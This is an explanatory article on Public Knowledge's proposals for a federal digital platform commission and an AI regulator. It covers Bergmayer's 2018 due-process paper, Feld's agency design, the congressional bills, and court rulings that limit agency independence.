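# John Bergmayer and Public Knowledge's proposals for a federal digital and AI regulator

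## John Bergmayer and his 2018 proposal on the power of platforms

Public Knowledge is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington that works on communications, internet and copyright policy. It was founded in 2001 and for years focused mainly on broadband, open internet rules and the balance of copyright law. In May 2018 it announced that it would work more on the large internet platforms, some of which had benefited from an open internet and could now obstruct it. It has since asked Congress for a federal Digital Platform Commission to oversee those platforms and for an expert AI regulator.

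John Bergmayer is legal director at Public Knowledge, which lists his fields as telecommunications, media, the internet and intellectual property. He argues for the public interest before courts and policymakers. He was senior counsel when the group released his paper *Even Under Kind Masters* in May 2018. The paper proposes that dominant platforms, meaning online services so large that users and businesses cannot easily do without them, should owe their users due process: notice, a fair hearing and a reasoned decision before or soon after the company acts against them. *Even Under Kind Masters* predates ChatGPT by more than four years and deals with social networks, online shops and app stores. But the later proposals depend on its explanation of why a private company's power might call for public oversight.

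### How an expert agency works

An expert agency is a government body with specialist staff that Congress empowers to oversee a field. A statute sets the agency's goals and limits, often in broad words such as "unfair" practices or "reasonable" rates, and the agency fills in the detail by rulemaking. It publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. Its staff can demand documents, investigate complaints and bring cases. A company that loses can go to a federal court, which may strike down a rule or order that exceeds the statute or lacks a reasoned basis. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading, so vague grants of power are riskier than before.

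Some agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cover most of the economy. The FTC handles competition and consumer protection. It is an independent commission, which means that several members lead it and the president could traditionally remove them only for cause. Other agencies are sector-specific regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone networks and broadcasting.

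In an antitrust suit, by contrast, a government enforcer or an injured rival goes to court over particular conduct, proves that the defendant has market power and has abused it, and asks a judge for a remedy. In a later paper on app stores, *Tending the Garden* (2020), Bergmayer gave two reasons why this falls short for platforms. Relief in a private suit may apply only to the defendant, and some harms, such as the suppression of speech or the loss of old software, are not harms to competition. Congress could instead write the detailed rules into law itself, but Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024) argues that individual statutes may go out of date or miss the platforms that matter. An agency can revise its rules without waiting for Congress, but this means that unelected officials make much of the law, and the firms they oversee have a strong incentive to seek their favor.

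### Why a private company would owe anyone due process

Bergmayer began with the mistakes that platforms make. A service with a billion users will close accounts and remove posts in error, and it loses little by leaving any one error uncorrected, though the user may lose a great deal. His examples were a rural customer who relies on Amazon for goods that no local shop sells, a reporter who works through Twitter, and a video maker who earns a living on YouTube. He could not say how often such errors happen. He cited press stories, including a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon banned shoppers for returning too many items, sometimes without telling them what they had done wrong. He conceded that the platforms' own counts of removals do not show how many were errors, so he was arguing for a right without a measure of the harm.

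The legal difficulty is that the US Constitution guarantees due process only against government. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), a case about racially restrictive housing agreements, the Supreme Court affirmed that limit but held that a court's enforcement of a private agreement is state action. Some legal scholars go further and argue that no power is purely private, because the state backs every contract and corporation. Bergmayer found this view appealing but chose not to rely on it, because he expected most people to resist it and because the same logic that entitled users to a hearing might also require Facebook to carry hate speech and pornography.

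He looked instead to the long American practice of using ordinary law to impose public duties on private businesses. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court held that an owner who puts property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. Common carriers, such as telephone companies, must serve everyone on reasonable terms. In *PruneYard* (1980), the Court let a state give speakers access to a private shopping center over the owner's objection. Under this approach, the Constitution is only a model for the safeguards, and another legal instrument makes them binding. The need for safeguards depends on how much power an institution has over people. Bergmayer pointed out that an insurer that refuses to cover a medical procedure can do more damage than a town that refuses a picnic permit. His title comes from Woodrow Wilson, who said of the industrial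 trusts that he did not care to live in "a country called free even under kind masters".

These precedents establish that lawmakers may impose such duties on some businesses. Whether a social network is enough like a telephone company is a separate question, and Bergmayer himself was wary of the comparison. A power company can serve a Ku Klux Klan leader without harming its other customers, but abuse that breaks no law can ruin a social network for its other users. He therefore left platforms free to choose their own rules and asked that they apply them fairly.

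### What the process consists of

For the content of due process Bergmayer went to Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge whose 1975 article "Some Kind of Hearing" set out the elements of a fair one. Adapted to platforms, they are:

- notice of the proposed action and the specific grounds for it, under rules that the platform has already made public;
- an unbiased tribunal, ideally one that does not depend on the platform in any way;
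- a chance to argue that the action is mistaken or out of proportion;
- the right to present evidence and call witnesses;
- the right to see the opposing evidence and question the people behind it;
- an advocate for users who want one, and a free process for those who would rather speak for themselves;
- a decision that rests only on the evidence presented, with a record of that evidence;
- written findings of fact, with reasons.

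In his view, most commercial arbitration does not provide an unbiased tribunal, because the company pays the arbitrator and may bring repeat business. He also argued that users subject to automated moderation should be able to insist that a human make or approve the final decision, and that an algorithm's decision should not stand if nobody can justify it in the individual case.

### Which platforms count as dominant

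None of this would apply to small forums. Due process protects people from serious loss at the hands of a much stronger party, and Bergmayer thought that both serious loss and such an imbalance of power were far more likely where a platform is dominant. He drew on telephone regulation to define dominance. In a 1980 order, the FCC divided carriers into two groups by market power, roughly the ability to overcharge customers, discriminate among them or cut them off unreasonably, and set different rules for each group. It looked at the number and size of competitors, barriers to entry, and whether customers had reasonable substitutes. If a carrier controlled a bottleneck, a facility that new entrants must share to survive, the FCC presumed that it had market power and needed close scrutiny.

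Bergmayer applied these criteria to platforms, where access to data or to an app store could be a bottleneck. He added a noneconomic criterion, the platform's social or political importance, which includes how badly exclusion would hurt a user. Twitter might qualify under this criterion because of its role in politics and journalism, even if its market power alone would not be enough.

The FCC could classify telephone carriers in advance because there were few kinds of them. Bergmayer thought platforms were too numerous and varied for that, although Facebook, Google search and Apple's app store looked like fairly clear cases of dominance. He proposed that the first user complaint against a platform trigger an inquiry into its dominance, which the platform could contest or concede. A finding of dominance would then bind the platform in every later case until it showed that circumstances had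 changed.

Bergmayer faulted the antitrust approach because it makes a plaintiff prove market power, which he thought no ordinary user should have to do. Yet under his own scheme the first complainant faces much the same inquiry, and he did not say who would carry the burden of proof.

He was tentative about enforcement too, and called for no specific bill. He doubted that a platform's internal appeals, such as those Facebook had announced the month before, could ever be impartial, and he saw no way for voluntary industry schemes to compel every dominant company to take part. He thought a European-style mixture was possible, in which platforms decide first and face fines if they fail in their duty, but it would make users repeat their effort on every platform. He ranked federal courts highest, with administrative law judges and independent regulatory agencies close behind. He suggested that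 the best answer may be a public body with legal authority and its own funding, which could rule on dominance and set some baseline substantive rules. Such a body would have many of the features of an expert agency, though he did not yet propose one by name.

### A closed account, step by step

Suppose a woman posts videos of street protests on YouTube and earns a share of the advertising revenue. Software flags three of the videos as promoting violence, and YouTube moves to close her account. Under Bergmayer's scheme, YouTube should warn her first, because she is no immediate danger to other users. The warning has to identify the three videos and explain how each one breaks a published rule, so a link to the community guidelines would not be enough. If she were actively harassing other users, YouTube could suspend her at once and hear her appeal afterwards.

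She takes the case to the tribunal, which first decides whether YouTube is dominant unless an earlier user has already established that. She argues that the footage is news reporting, submits the unedited recordings, and points to a broadcaster's channel that YouTube allows to show the same scenes. YouTube must hand over the documents it relied on. If a moderator reviewed the videos, she may question that moderator, though the tribunal can screen her questions for relevance. If there was only the software's score, and no one at YouTube can explain it with reference to her videos, the tribunal disregards it.

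The tribunal then explains its findings in writing, and it has to address her evidence instead of repeating the charge. If it concludes that one video did break the rule, it can let YouTube remove that video but reverse the account closure as disproportionate. The tribunal may publish the decision without her name, and the next filmmaker in her position can cite it.

### Cost and free speech

All of this takes staff and time, and large platforms make a huge number of such decisions. Bergmayer replied that nobody needs a full hearing before a platform deletes spam, that the process is for users who believe the company has wronged them, and that dominant companies have the resources. He also quoted a passage in which Friendly accepted that some decisions are too small to justify any hearing. But Bergmayer didn't estimate how many users would appeal or what a case would cost, and spammers can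 appeal too. In *Tending the Garden* he added that platforms must build in safeguards against abuse and ways to dispense with trivial disputes. Without such a filter, free hearings with cross-examination do not look workable for services with billions of users.

He had firmer answers for critics who say that regulation entrenches incumbents or that new rivals will unseat them anyway. New entrants are not dominant, so the duty would not apply to them. Facebook overtook Myspace mainly by signing up people who were new to the internet, he argued, and new rivals will find that harder once nearly everyone is online. And a company that will be dominant only briefly can still treat its users fairly during that time.

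Free speech is a harder problem, because when a public tribunal orders YouTube to keep a channel it wanted to close, the government is deciding what a private company must carry. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts in a curated feed as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. In 2022, a federal appeals court had found that Florida probably could not require platforms to explain every removal in detail. Another appeals court upheld comparable rules in Texas, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back without settling whether states can require such explanations.

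Bergmayer wrote before those rulings and did not answer the objection directly, but his argument partly addresses it. He took no position on what a platform's rules should be, so the tribunal would mostly hold a company to standards it had announced itself. In its post on the paper's release, Public Knowledge also wrote that platforms should not use the First Amendment as a shield against economic regulation. That point somewhat helps a seller whose Amazon account disappears, since the dispute is commercial, but it helps the protest filmmaker much less. Deciding whether her footage promotes violence is an editorial judgment, and a tribunal that can soften the penalty substitutes its own judgment for the platform's. A duty only to give notice and reasons would probably stand a better chance in court than a power to reverse the platform's decisions.

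### App stores, the agency and Section 230

*Tending the Garden* applied the 2018 ideas to the companies that decide which software runs on a phone. Bergmayer wanted to limit their control without abolishing it, because he credited it with keeping malware off ordinary people's devices. He wanted dominant app stores to let users install software from outside the store if a recognized authority had verified the developer's identity. He also wanted them to let users change default apps, to stop taking a cut of e-books and subscriptions sold inside other companies' apps, and to give developers due process when the store rejects or removes their work. He granted that these changes would take company money and staff, but judged the public benefit worth it.

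It is also where he came closest to calling for an agency himself. He described his recommendations as requirements for a sector-specific platform regulator to apply, and he cited his colleague Harold Feld's 2019 book, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, for the case for such a regulator. His colleagues wrote the agency proposals. A 2026 bibliography by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, credits the 2025 version to Feld and Lisa Macpherson.

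Without such an agency, lawsuits are one of the few checks on AI companies, and their success depends largely on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what others post. *Sorry Sydney*, an early 2023 post by Public Knowledge, argued that the law does not protect chatbots, because a language model generates new content and a service remains liable for content it helps to develop, even in part. A year later, Bergmayer told The Washington Post (2024) that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, could ruin publishers that depend on search traffic. He said that liability rules that push search engines to keep sending readers to other sites might be "a really good outcome". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, warned in the same report that legal uncertainty would hurt small firms and open-source developers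 most. Matt Perault had already argued in Lawfare for extending some protection to language models; Public Knowledge replied that small restaurants are not allowed to poison people just because lawsuits hurt them more. As of October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, no court had definitively settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots, and Character.AI, a chatbot company then fighting a lawsuit over harm to a user, had not raised it as a defense.

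## The proposed Digital Platform Commission

Harold Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, made the group's fullest case for a platform regulator in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019). He proposed a federal statute for digital platforms and an agency to enforce it. He defined a digital platform as an internet service that connects two or more groups of users, grows more useful as more people join, and lets members of the public take several roles. On eBay, for example, the same person can buy and sell. Rules such as those against fraud would cover platforms of every size, but most competition rules would cover only dominant ones. Feld wanted to identify dominant platforms by the "cost of exclusion", meaning how much a business or person loses when a platform shuts them out.

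Feld took his model from the history of communications law. In 1910 Congress put telephones under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was busy with railroads and gave telephones little attention. Congress assigned radio to the Commerce Department in 1912 and to a new Federal Radio Commission in 1927, then combined telephone and radio regulation in the FCC in 1934. Feld concluded that an agency focused on one industry tends to neglect another, and that Congress may need several attempts to get the structure right.

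In 2019, Bergmayer thought a new agency was in many ways the cleanest solution, but he left open the possibility of expanding the FTC or the FCC. In *Building the Digital Platform Commission* (2025), he and Lisa Macpherson, Public Knowledge's policy director, called for a new independent commission similar to the FCC.

### The commission's powers

When it announced the paper in April 2025, Public Knowledge asked for broad powers over competition, consumer protection and research. Some of the detail comes from Feld's book and from the group's factsheets, among them *Digital Regulator*. Taken together, they would give the commission these powers:

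- Rulemaking. The commission could write binding rules for the whole sector, with lighter duties for small platforms than for large ones.
- Research. It would study platforms itself and also make data available to academics and civil society groups, a point that Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in their *Annotated Bibliography* of such proposals, single out as a main theme of the 2025 paper.
- Compliance monitoring. Its staff would check whether companies follow the rules, and would test algorithms for discrimination and general fairness.
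- Remedies. It could make a company change its conduct. Feld's book also allows for breaking a company up, but only as a last resort, because breakups are very hard to carry out and the market may drift back toward concentration.
- Enforcement in court. The commission could bring its own cases.
- Interoperability. Platforms would have to open technical interfaces to competitors, so that someone could leave a social network without losing touch with the friends who stay.
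- Non-discrimination. A platform would have to offer similar businesses similar terms. It could not, for instance, ship its own goods faster than those of a rival seller who uses the same warehouse.
- Merger review. The commission would examine mergers alongside the antitrust agencies, and dominant platforms would face limits on buying other companies, even ones that do not compete with them directly.
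- Limits on self-preferencing, which is when a platform favors its own products. *Digital Regulator* calls for a ban. The May 2024 proposal from Public Knowledge asks for something milder, audits that look for hidden self-preferencing.

### A store that ranks its own batteries first

Suppose a small company sells rechargeable batteries through a dominant online store. The store launches its own brand of batteries, and within a month the company's batteries fall from the first page of search results to the fourth. The store may have demoted a competitor, or customers may prefer the new brand. The company can't tell which, because the store holds nearly all the evidence.

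An antitrust suit would probably take the seller several years, as the government's own cases have. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and in September 2025 a judge ordered remedies that still let Google pay to be the default search engine on other companies' devices. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025. Neither case was about a store's product rankings, but a battery seller with far less money than the government would be unlikely to finish sooner.

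Under Feld's scheme, the seller files a complaint with the commission and needs only enough evidence to make discrimination seem likely, such as sales records and search results from before and after the launch. The burden then shifts to the store. The commission or a neutral tester runs what Feld called a black-box test, feeding searches into the ranking system and studying the results without revealing the code. It might enter two products that are nearly identical except for who owns the brand. The seller and the store receive detailed results, and the public sees a shorter version that protects trade secrets.

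The seller wouldn't have to prove that the store meant to harm anyone. If the test revealed a bias toward the store's own brand, the store could still argue that the bias served a legitimate purpose, such as faster delivery, but it would have to show that it could not achieve that purpose another way. Feld wanted the commission to have 60 days to dismiss a consumer's informal complaint or take it further. He also asked for strict time limits on formal complaints, without giving a number. If the commission missed them, the seller could treat the silence as a refusal and go to court. Once the commission understood the practice, it could write a rule for every dominant store.

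Feld's own history shows that agencies can be slower than courts. In 2000, plaintiffs sued over the price of phone calls from prison. The court referred the matter to the FCC in 2001, which issued interim rules in 2013. A court reversed the agency's final rules in 2017.

Two rules from the 1992 Cable Act are a closer comparison. One stopped cable companies from withholding the channels they owned from satellite rivals. It worked fairly well because the FCC could compare any offer with contracts the same channels had signed elsewhere. The other barred cable companies from favoring their own channels in choosing what to carry. It mostly failed, partly because a company could nearly always find another reason to reject a channel. A ranking dispute looks more like the second case. Feld proposes black-box testing to supply the missing benchmark, so much depends on whether the tests work. He conceded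 that the standards for them would take time to develop and might end up in litigation, so the first battery seller could wait years.

Congress could also ban self-preferencing directly. Perlman (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reintroduce Bill To Rein In Big Tech Platforms* that senators reintroduced a bill in June 2026 to stop large platforms from giving their own products an unfair advantage. To enforce a ban, someone would still have to determine why a product had moved down in a platform's search results.

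### The July 2024 workshop

Feld and Macpherson drew on listening sessions and a workshop with 25 experts in July 2024. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025), the participants included Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman; Emma Llansó of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy; and Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown. Wheeler had written the foreword to Feld's book and co-written a similar agency proposal in 2020, so the group included at least one existing supporter of the idea. The participants' disagreements about design are more informative than their support for the general idea.

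Participants considered three designs. An independent commission tends to follow proper procedure, especially when members from the minority party can object. An executive agency, which answers to the president, might act faster but could have trouble balancing its authority with that of other agencies. Some participants suggested a research body modeled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the US Commission on Civil Rights, which would set standards and promote transparency but have no enforcement power. Most participants agreed that a regulator needs rulemaking, enforcement and research powers, perhaps along the lines of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which largely rules out the research body.

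The group disagreed about whether to give authority over privacy to the new agency or leave it with the FTC. Two months earlier, Public Knowledge had proposed that the new regulator oversee privacy on platforms and that Congress pass a separate privacy law for the rest of the economy. One argument for giving the platform regulator at least some authority over privacy is that a dominant company's store of personal data can keep rivals out of the market. But platforms and other companies trade personal data with each other, so two regulators would have to track it.

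Prem Trivedi of New America, a Washington think tank, spoke at the launch of the 2025 paper that April. According to New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025), he praised the plan's ambition but wanted it to deal explicitly with gaps in privacy, content moderation and algorithmic fairness. He added that Congress would still need to clarify and strengthen the FTC's powers over privacy and cybersecurity. Some members of Congress prefer a third option, a separate privacy agency, and in 2026 they reintroduced a bill to create one.

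### Why a new agency, and why it would cover AI

Feld and Macpherson concede that a new agency under a new statute would be difficult to achieve, but they think it better than stretching an old statute or enlarging an existing agency. Feld had given most of the reasons in 2019. He argued that the FTC mainly acts after a company has done something wrong, whereas his proposed statute would have a regulator promote competition in advance. He also noted that the FTC had no experience with online harassment or political disinformation.

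The FCC has more relevant experience, but Feld worried that it might favor the telephone and cable companies it already knew. It had previously delayed television to protect radio and held back cable to protect broadcasters. Congress has also largely confined the FCC to physical networks and the companies licensed to use them, which limits the government's influence over what people say. Feld saw a constitutional risk in weakening that limit by giving the FCC power over social media.

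Support for a specialist agency extends beyond Public Knowledge. At the State of the Net conference in February 2026, Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, said that to oversee AI "you actually need another agency". He and the other panelists thought a body focused on the digital economy would protect consumers better than the FCC or FTC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy* (2026). Chris Lewis, Public Knowledge's chief executive, said that states had acted because Washington had not, and that AI now affects energy, water, privacy, copyright and free speech. His list is a good argument for federal expertise but a weaker one for a platform regulator, since a data center's water supply has little to do with how a platform treats its users.

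Public Knowledge first treated an AI regulator as a separate idea, but in the 2025 paper it proposed putting AI tools under the platform commission. In its 2024 answers to common questions, the group explained that AI is a tool platforms use, for example to rank products, and that services such as ChatGPT are also platforms. It saw familiar competition problems in the AI industry, with high capital costs and few skilled workers, as well as gaps in consumer protection. A single agency would not have to decide whether a biased shopping recommendation was a platform problem or an AI problem.

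A chatbot mostly connects a user with a company's own model, so it does not obviously meet Feld's 2019 definition of a digital platform, which requires a service to bring different groups of people together. A statute would need a wider definition to cover chatbots.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the first Digital Platform Commission Act, S. 4201, on May 12, 2022. He had no cosponsor, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2022). Representative Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a companion bill, H.R. 7858, a week later. Public Knowledge welcomed both bills, but neither got out of committee. Welch moved to the Senate in January 2023 and joined Bennet on a new version, S. 1671, that May. Two days before its introduction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI. Axios' *Bennet updates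 digital agency bill* (2023) reported that the hearing had helped Bennet's idea gain momentum.

The 2022 bill covered algorithms that determine how a platform presents information to users. The 2023 version added algorithms that make decisions or generate content, and expanded the definition of a digital platform to include services whose content comes mainly from algorithms, according to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) from Senator Michael Bennet's office.

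The 2023 bill would create a commission of five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from the same party. Its budget would start at $100 million a year and rise to $500 million. It could designate some platforms as "systemically important", based partly on how much a person would be harmed by exclusion from them, and set special rules for them. Civil penalties could reach 15 percent of a company's annual global revenue. The bill is more cautious on mergers than Public Knowledge's factsheet, as the commission could only make a recommendation, which the Justice Department and the FTC would have to give substantial weight.

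Later in 2023, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, S. 2597. It would also create a commission for online platforms, whose remit would extend to privacy and national security. Neither bill advanced, and the March 2026 bibliography by Lenhart and Ramzanali lists no later version of either.

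### Judges, presidents and capture

Even if Congress passed such a bill, the commission would have less freedom than the FCC had when Feld wrote his book, because *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies. Feld and Macpherson acknowledge that the ruling makes it harder for Congress to delegate power.

The 1992 cable law covered only channels delivered by satellite, so cable companies began sending regional sports over land lines instead. The FCC took more than 15 years to close the loophole, relying on a broad clause against unfair methods of competition. Feld concluded that a statute should combine a list of banned practices with a general standard that covers whatever companies invent next. The list should hold up well after *Loper Bright*, but the general standard is riskier because a court could read it more narrowly than the commission does.

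Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so explicitly. The 2023 bill tries to do this, for example by telling the commission to define which platforms have a significant national impact. But courts also require clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A commission with power over the country's largest companies would face that requirement early.

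The choice of an independent commission has fared worse. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, and one of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, sued. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", but the administration had told her only that her service did not fit its priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

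Congress could write the same protection against dismissal into a new statute, but it would probably have no effect. The case for a commission at the workshop depended partly on minority members who insist on proper procedure, and a president can now dismiss them. Public Knowledge also wants the regulator to develop guidelines for content moderation. A president who can fire its members could use those guidelines to press platforms to treat his critics badly. A commission would still have to deliberate and vote, which has some value, but it would lack most of the independence that once set it apart from an executive agency.

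In February 2026, four months before the ruling, George Washington University's IDDP and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator held a summit on a new digital regulator with Feld and other experts. *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali 2026) listed questions the summit left open, including whether a commission or a single director would work better and how an agency's work could survive a change of administration. Ramzanali had recommended a single director for a privacy agency in 2021. The ruling removes one of the main objections to that model, since a president can now fire commissioners as easily as a director.

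Some of Feld's safeguards do not depend on who runs the commission, so they matter more after *Slaughter*. He wanted injured users and businesses to be able to sue on their own, and state law to remain in force unless the commission could justify displacing a particular law, with that justification reviewable in federal court.

They also help against capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Feld took this risk seriously, though he thought opponents of regulation had turned it into dogma, and his accounts of the FCC and television describe capture or something close to it. An agency that deals with only one industry is especially vulnerable. His main answer was to keep the antitrust agencies involved, because the Justice Department broke up AT&T when the FCC would not. But a new regulator could accidentally weaken antitrust law. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court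 limited antitrust law's reach where a regulator already supervised the conduct, so Feld wanted the statute to specify, for each of the commission's tools, whether antitrust law still applies.

The commission's funding could also make it vulnerable to capture. The summit's agenda includes the question of whether industry fees could replace annual appropriations. Fees would make the commission less dependent on Congress, but its budget would then depend on the companies it regulates.

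The 2023 bill also gives those companies a formal role. An 18-member council would propose codes and technical standards, and platforms would hold six of the seats. The rest would go to technical experts and to public interest groups, academics and other people with no financial stake. The platforms could not outvote the other members, and the council's proposals would not be binding without the commission's approval. But six companies with large legal staffs could do much of the drafting, especially if the other members have other full-time jobs. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules for commissioners and calls for an outside panel, also appointed by the president, to judge after five years whether the commission should continue.

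## The proposed AI regulator and the harms it should address first

Ryan Clough, then Public Knowledge's general counsel, made the group's first case for a federal AI authority in October 2018, in a paper called *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy*. He argued that AI can misjudge anyone but is much more likely to misjudge people with little power, who also have less recourse when it happens. He wanted a body of specialists to help the rest of the government deal with the technology. Public Knowledge listed five functions for it when it released the paper, and Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* described what each would involve:

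- supporting sector-specific regulators on problems they share, such as bias, privacy and transparency, so that agencies working separately do not duplicate each other's efforts;
- protecting public values when the government itself buys and uses AI, partly by keeping agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor;
- bringing AI practitioners into the civil service, where any agency could consult them;
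- finding gaps in the law, for instance over liability, and working on slower problems such as economic disruption;
- coordinating American strategy on international AI governance, including toward China.

Clough expected the shared problems to dominate because advanced systems often behave in ways that have no close parallel in human decision-making. But the authority he proposed would not be an overarching regulator or have sweeping power to make rules, Axios reported. A president could have created parts of it by executive order, but creating all of it would have required an act of Congress.

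### From adviser to regulator

On May 16, 2023, the day Sam Altman endorsed an AI agency at a Senate hearing, Public Knowledge sent a Senate subcommittee a letter signed by Charlotte Slaiman, then the group's competition policy director. She wanted existing agencies to keep enforcing current law against fraudulent or discriminatory AI products, but she also asked Congress to give experts the authority to "set and enforce rules" (Public Knowledge, 2023).

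In June, Nicholas Garcia, a policy counsel at the group, answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2023) asked for a federal regulator with rulemaking and enforcement power over private companies that develop or deploy AI, acknowledging that he was going beyond Clough's five functions. He said Congress should either create a new agency or greatly expand an existing one. Garcia, Macpherson and colleagues (2023) repeated the request to the White House science office in July, in a filing also titled *Comments of Public Knowledge*. Bergmayer's name does not appear on any of these documents.

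Garcia's main reason was that experts can revise rules faster than Congress can amend a statute, which is also Public Knowledge's reason for a platform agency. He wanted to avoid classification problems like those at the FCC, which has reversed itself several times on how to classify broadband. A single regulator could also set uniform standards and simplify negotiations with other countries.

Garcia also wanted the regulator to house the National AI Research Resource, a planned pool of computing power and data for researchers. A government task force had suggested the National Science Foundation, but Garcia thought a regulator could better hold recipients to public standards. The regulator would then both sponsor and police AI research. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it had the same two roles in nuclear power.

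Garcia wrote that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would warmly welcome such a regulator. Altman and Microsoft had called for a new agency, but in the passage Garcia cited, Google asked only for "sound government policies". Support from the largest companies is also an odd argument for a group worried about regulatory capture to make.

### How the hybrid approach would work

In its 2023 filings, Public Knowledge called for a hybrid approach, with existing regulators handling AI harms in their own fields and a central AI regulator coordinating them and filling gaps. Garcia gave tenant-screening software as one example. He credited the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) with guidance on how such software may violate the Fair Housing Act, and cited a brief the Justice Department filed that January in a lawsuit on the subject.

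A landlord might turn away a woman because a screening company's software gave her a low score. She suspects that the software gives lower scores to people from her mostly Black neighborhood, and she complains to HUD. HUD already knows the rental market and the law. It can look at whom the software rejects, check whether the score predicts unpaid rent, and bring a charge of discrimination. Garcia thinks HUD needs no new statute to do this, because using software to discriminate is still discrimination.

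The central regulator would help where HUD lacks expertise or authority. It could lend engineers to HUD to test the software. If the same company also scores borrowers and job applicants, the regulator could pass the test results to the agencies that oversee lending and hiring, which would otherwise have to start again. It could write a testing standard for all scoring software and apply it to any that federal agencies buy. If the fault lay in a general-purpose model that the screening company licensed from a large AI developer, the central regulator would have power over that developer even if HUD did not.

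Garcia did not explain what happens when the two agencies disagree. If the software meets the central regulator's standard but HUD finds it discriminatory, a statute has to specify which agency's judgment prevails.

The plan also assumes the existing regulators can do their jobs. Garcia warned that they needed more staff, especially technologists, and in some areas new legal powers. One of his examples of an agency already at work was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had confirmed that lenders must explain a credit denial even when a complex algorithm made the decision. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier wrote in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* that the administration had since dismantled the bureau. A central regulator would be an unreliable substitute, because after *Slaughter* the same president could replace its leaders too.

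Public Knowledge has changed its mind about whether the central AI regulator should be part of the digital platform agency. In May 2023, Slaiman wanted it to be. A month later, Garcia described the two as distinct. The platform agency would be one more sector-specific regulator, responsible for AI in social media, search and online shopping, while the AI regulator's authority would extend to every field. He acknowledged that Congress might have good reasons to combine them, since platforms collect much of the data that AI depends on and rely on algorithms themselves. The 2025 paper did combine them. The tenant's case is a reason to be cautious about this, because a screening company is not a platform. An agency that spends most of its time on Amazon and Google could neglect her, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission neglected telephones.

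### Who decides what is risky

In the June filing, Garcia also answered a question about how rules should vary with risk. His answer, which he called "simple, if unsatisfying," was that risk depends on context and sector regulators are best placed to judge it. He argued against a general standard such as the "sensitive domains" in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles that the White House published in 2022.

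Such a standard can cover too much. If health counts as a sensitive domain, a regulator may have to spend time on software that orders a hospital's linen as well as software that reads its X-rays. The standard can also leave out important domains. Garcia and colleagues pointed out in July that the Blueprint's initial list omitted communications networks, although people depend on them for news, private conversation and political debate.

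A list has advantages that Garcia did not address. Companies know in advance whether it covers them, and it still applies when an agency's leaders would prefer to do nothing. The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission can amend the list, which addresses part of his objection.

### Can one agency regulate all AI?

On the day of the May 2023 hearing, Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, argued that one agency for all AI makes no more sense than one agency for all human decisions. Omaar said harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in healthcare, so regulators need to know their industries. Omaar added that the United States never created a federal internet agency or required internet companies to get licenses, and that existing regulators adapted instead.

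Omaar was responding to the senators, who had discussed licenses for AI companies. Garcia did not ask for licenses in the June filing, and the hybrid approach mostly addresses the point about expertise, since HUD would still handle housing. Omaar and Garcia both wanted Congress to give federal regulators more technical expertise and to pass a national privacy law.

They still disagree about whether anyone should have power over AI in general. The authority Clough proposed in 2018 would mainly have advised other agencies, so Omaar's objection largely doesn't apply to it. The 2023 version could write and enforce its own rules, so a bank or hospital might answer to two regulators that define harm differently. Garcia's safeguard was to let experts decide when to enforce a requirement, but companies would have to trust the regulator to show restraint.

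Garcia drew the opposite lesson from the internet. In his account, policymakers stood by while commercial surveillance, addictive design and anticompetitive mergers took hold. He also faulted early internet laws for being too rigid, so he was not simply asking for more regulation sooner. Omaar's plan also has a gap, because even with better-trained bank examiners, a company that develops a general-purpose model may not belong to any regulated industry.

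### Existential risk in the July 2023 comments

The White House science office asked what the country's priorities for AI should be. Garcia, Macpherson and two colleagues devoted part of their reply to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. They wrote that there is "a need to mitigate existential risk", even if its probability is low, and that safeguards must be in place before the technology advances beyond the government's ability to control it.

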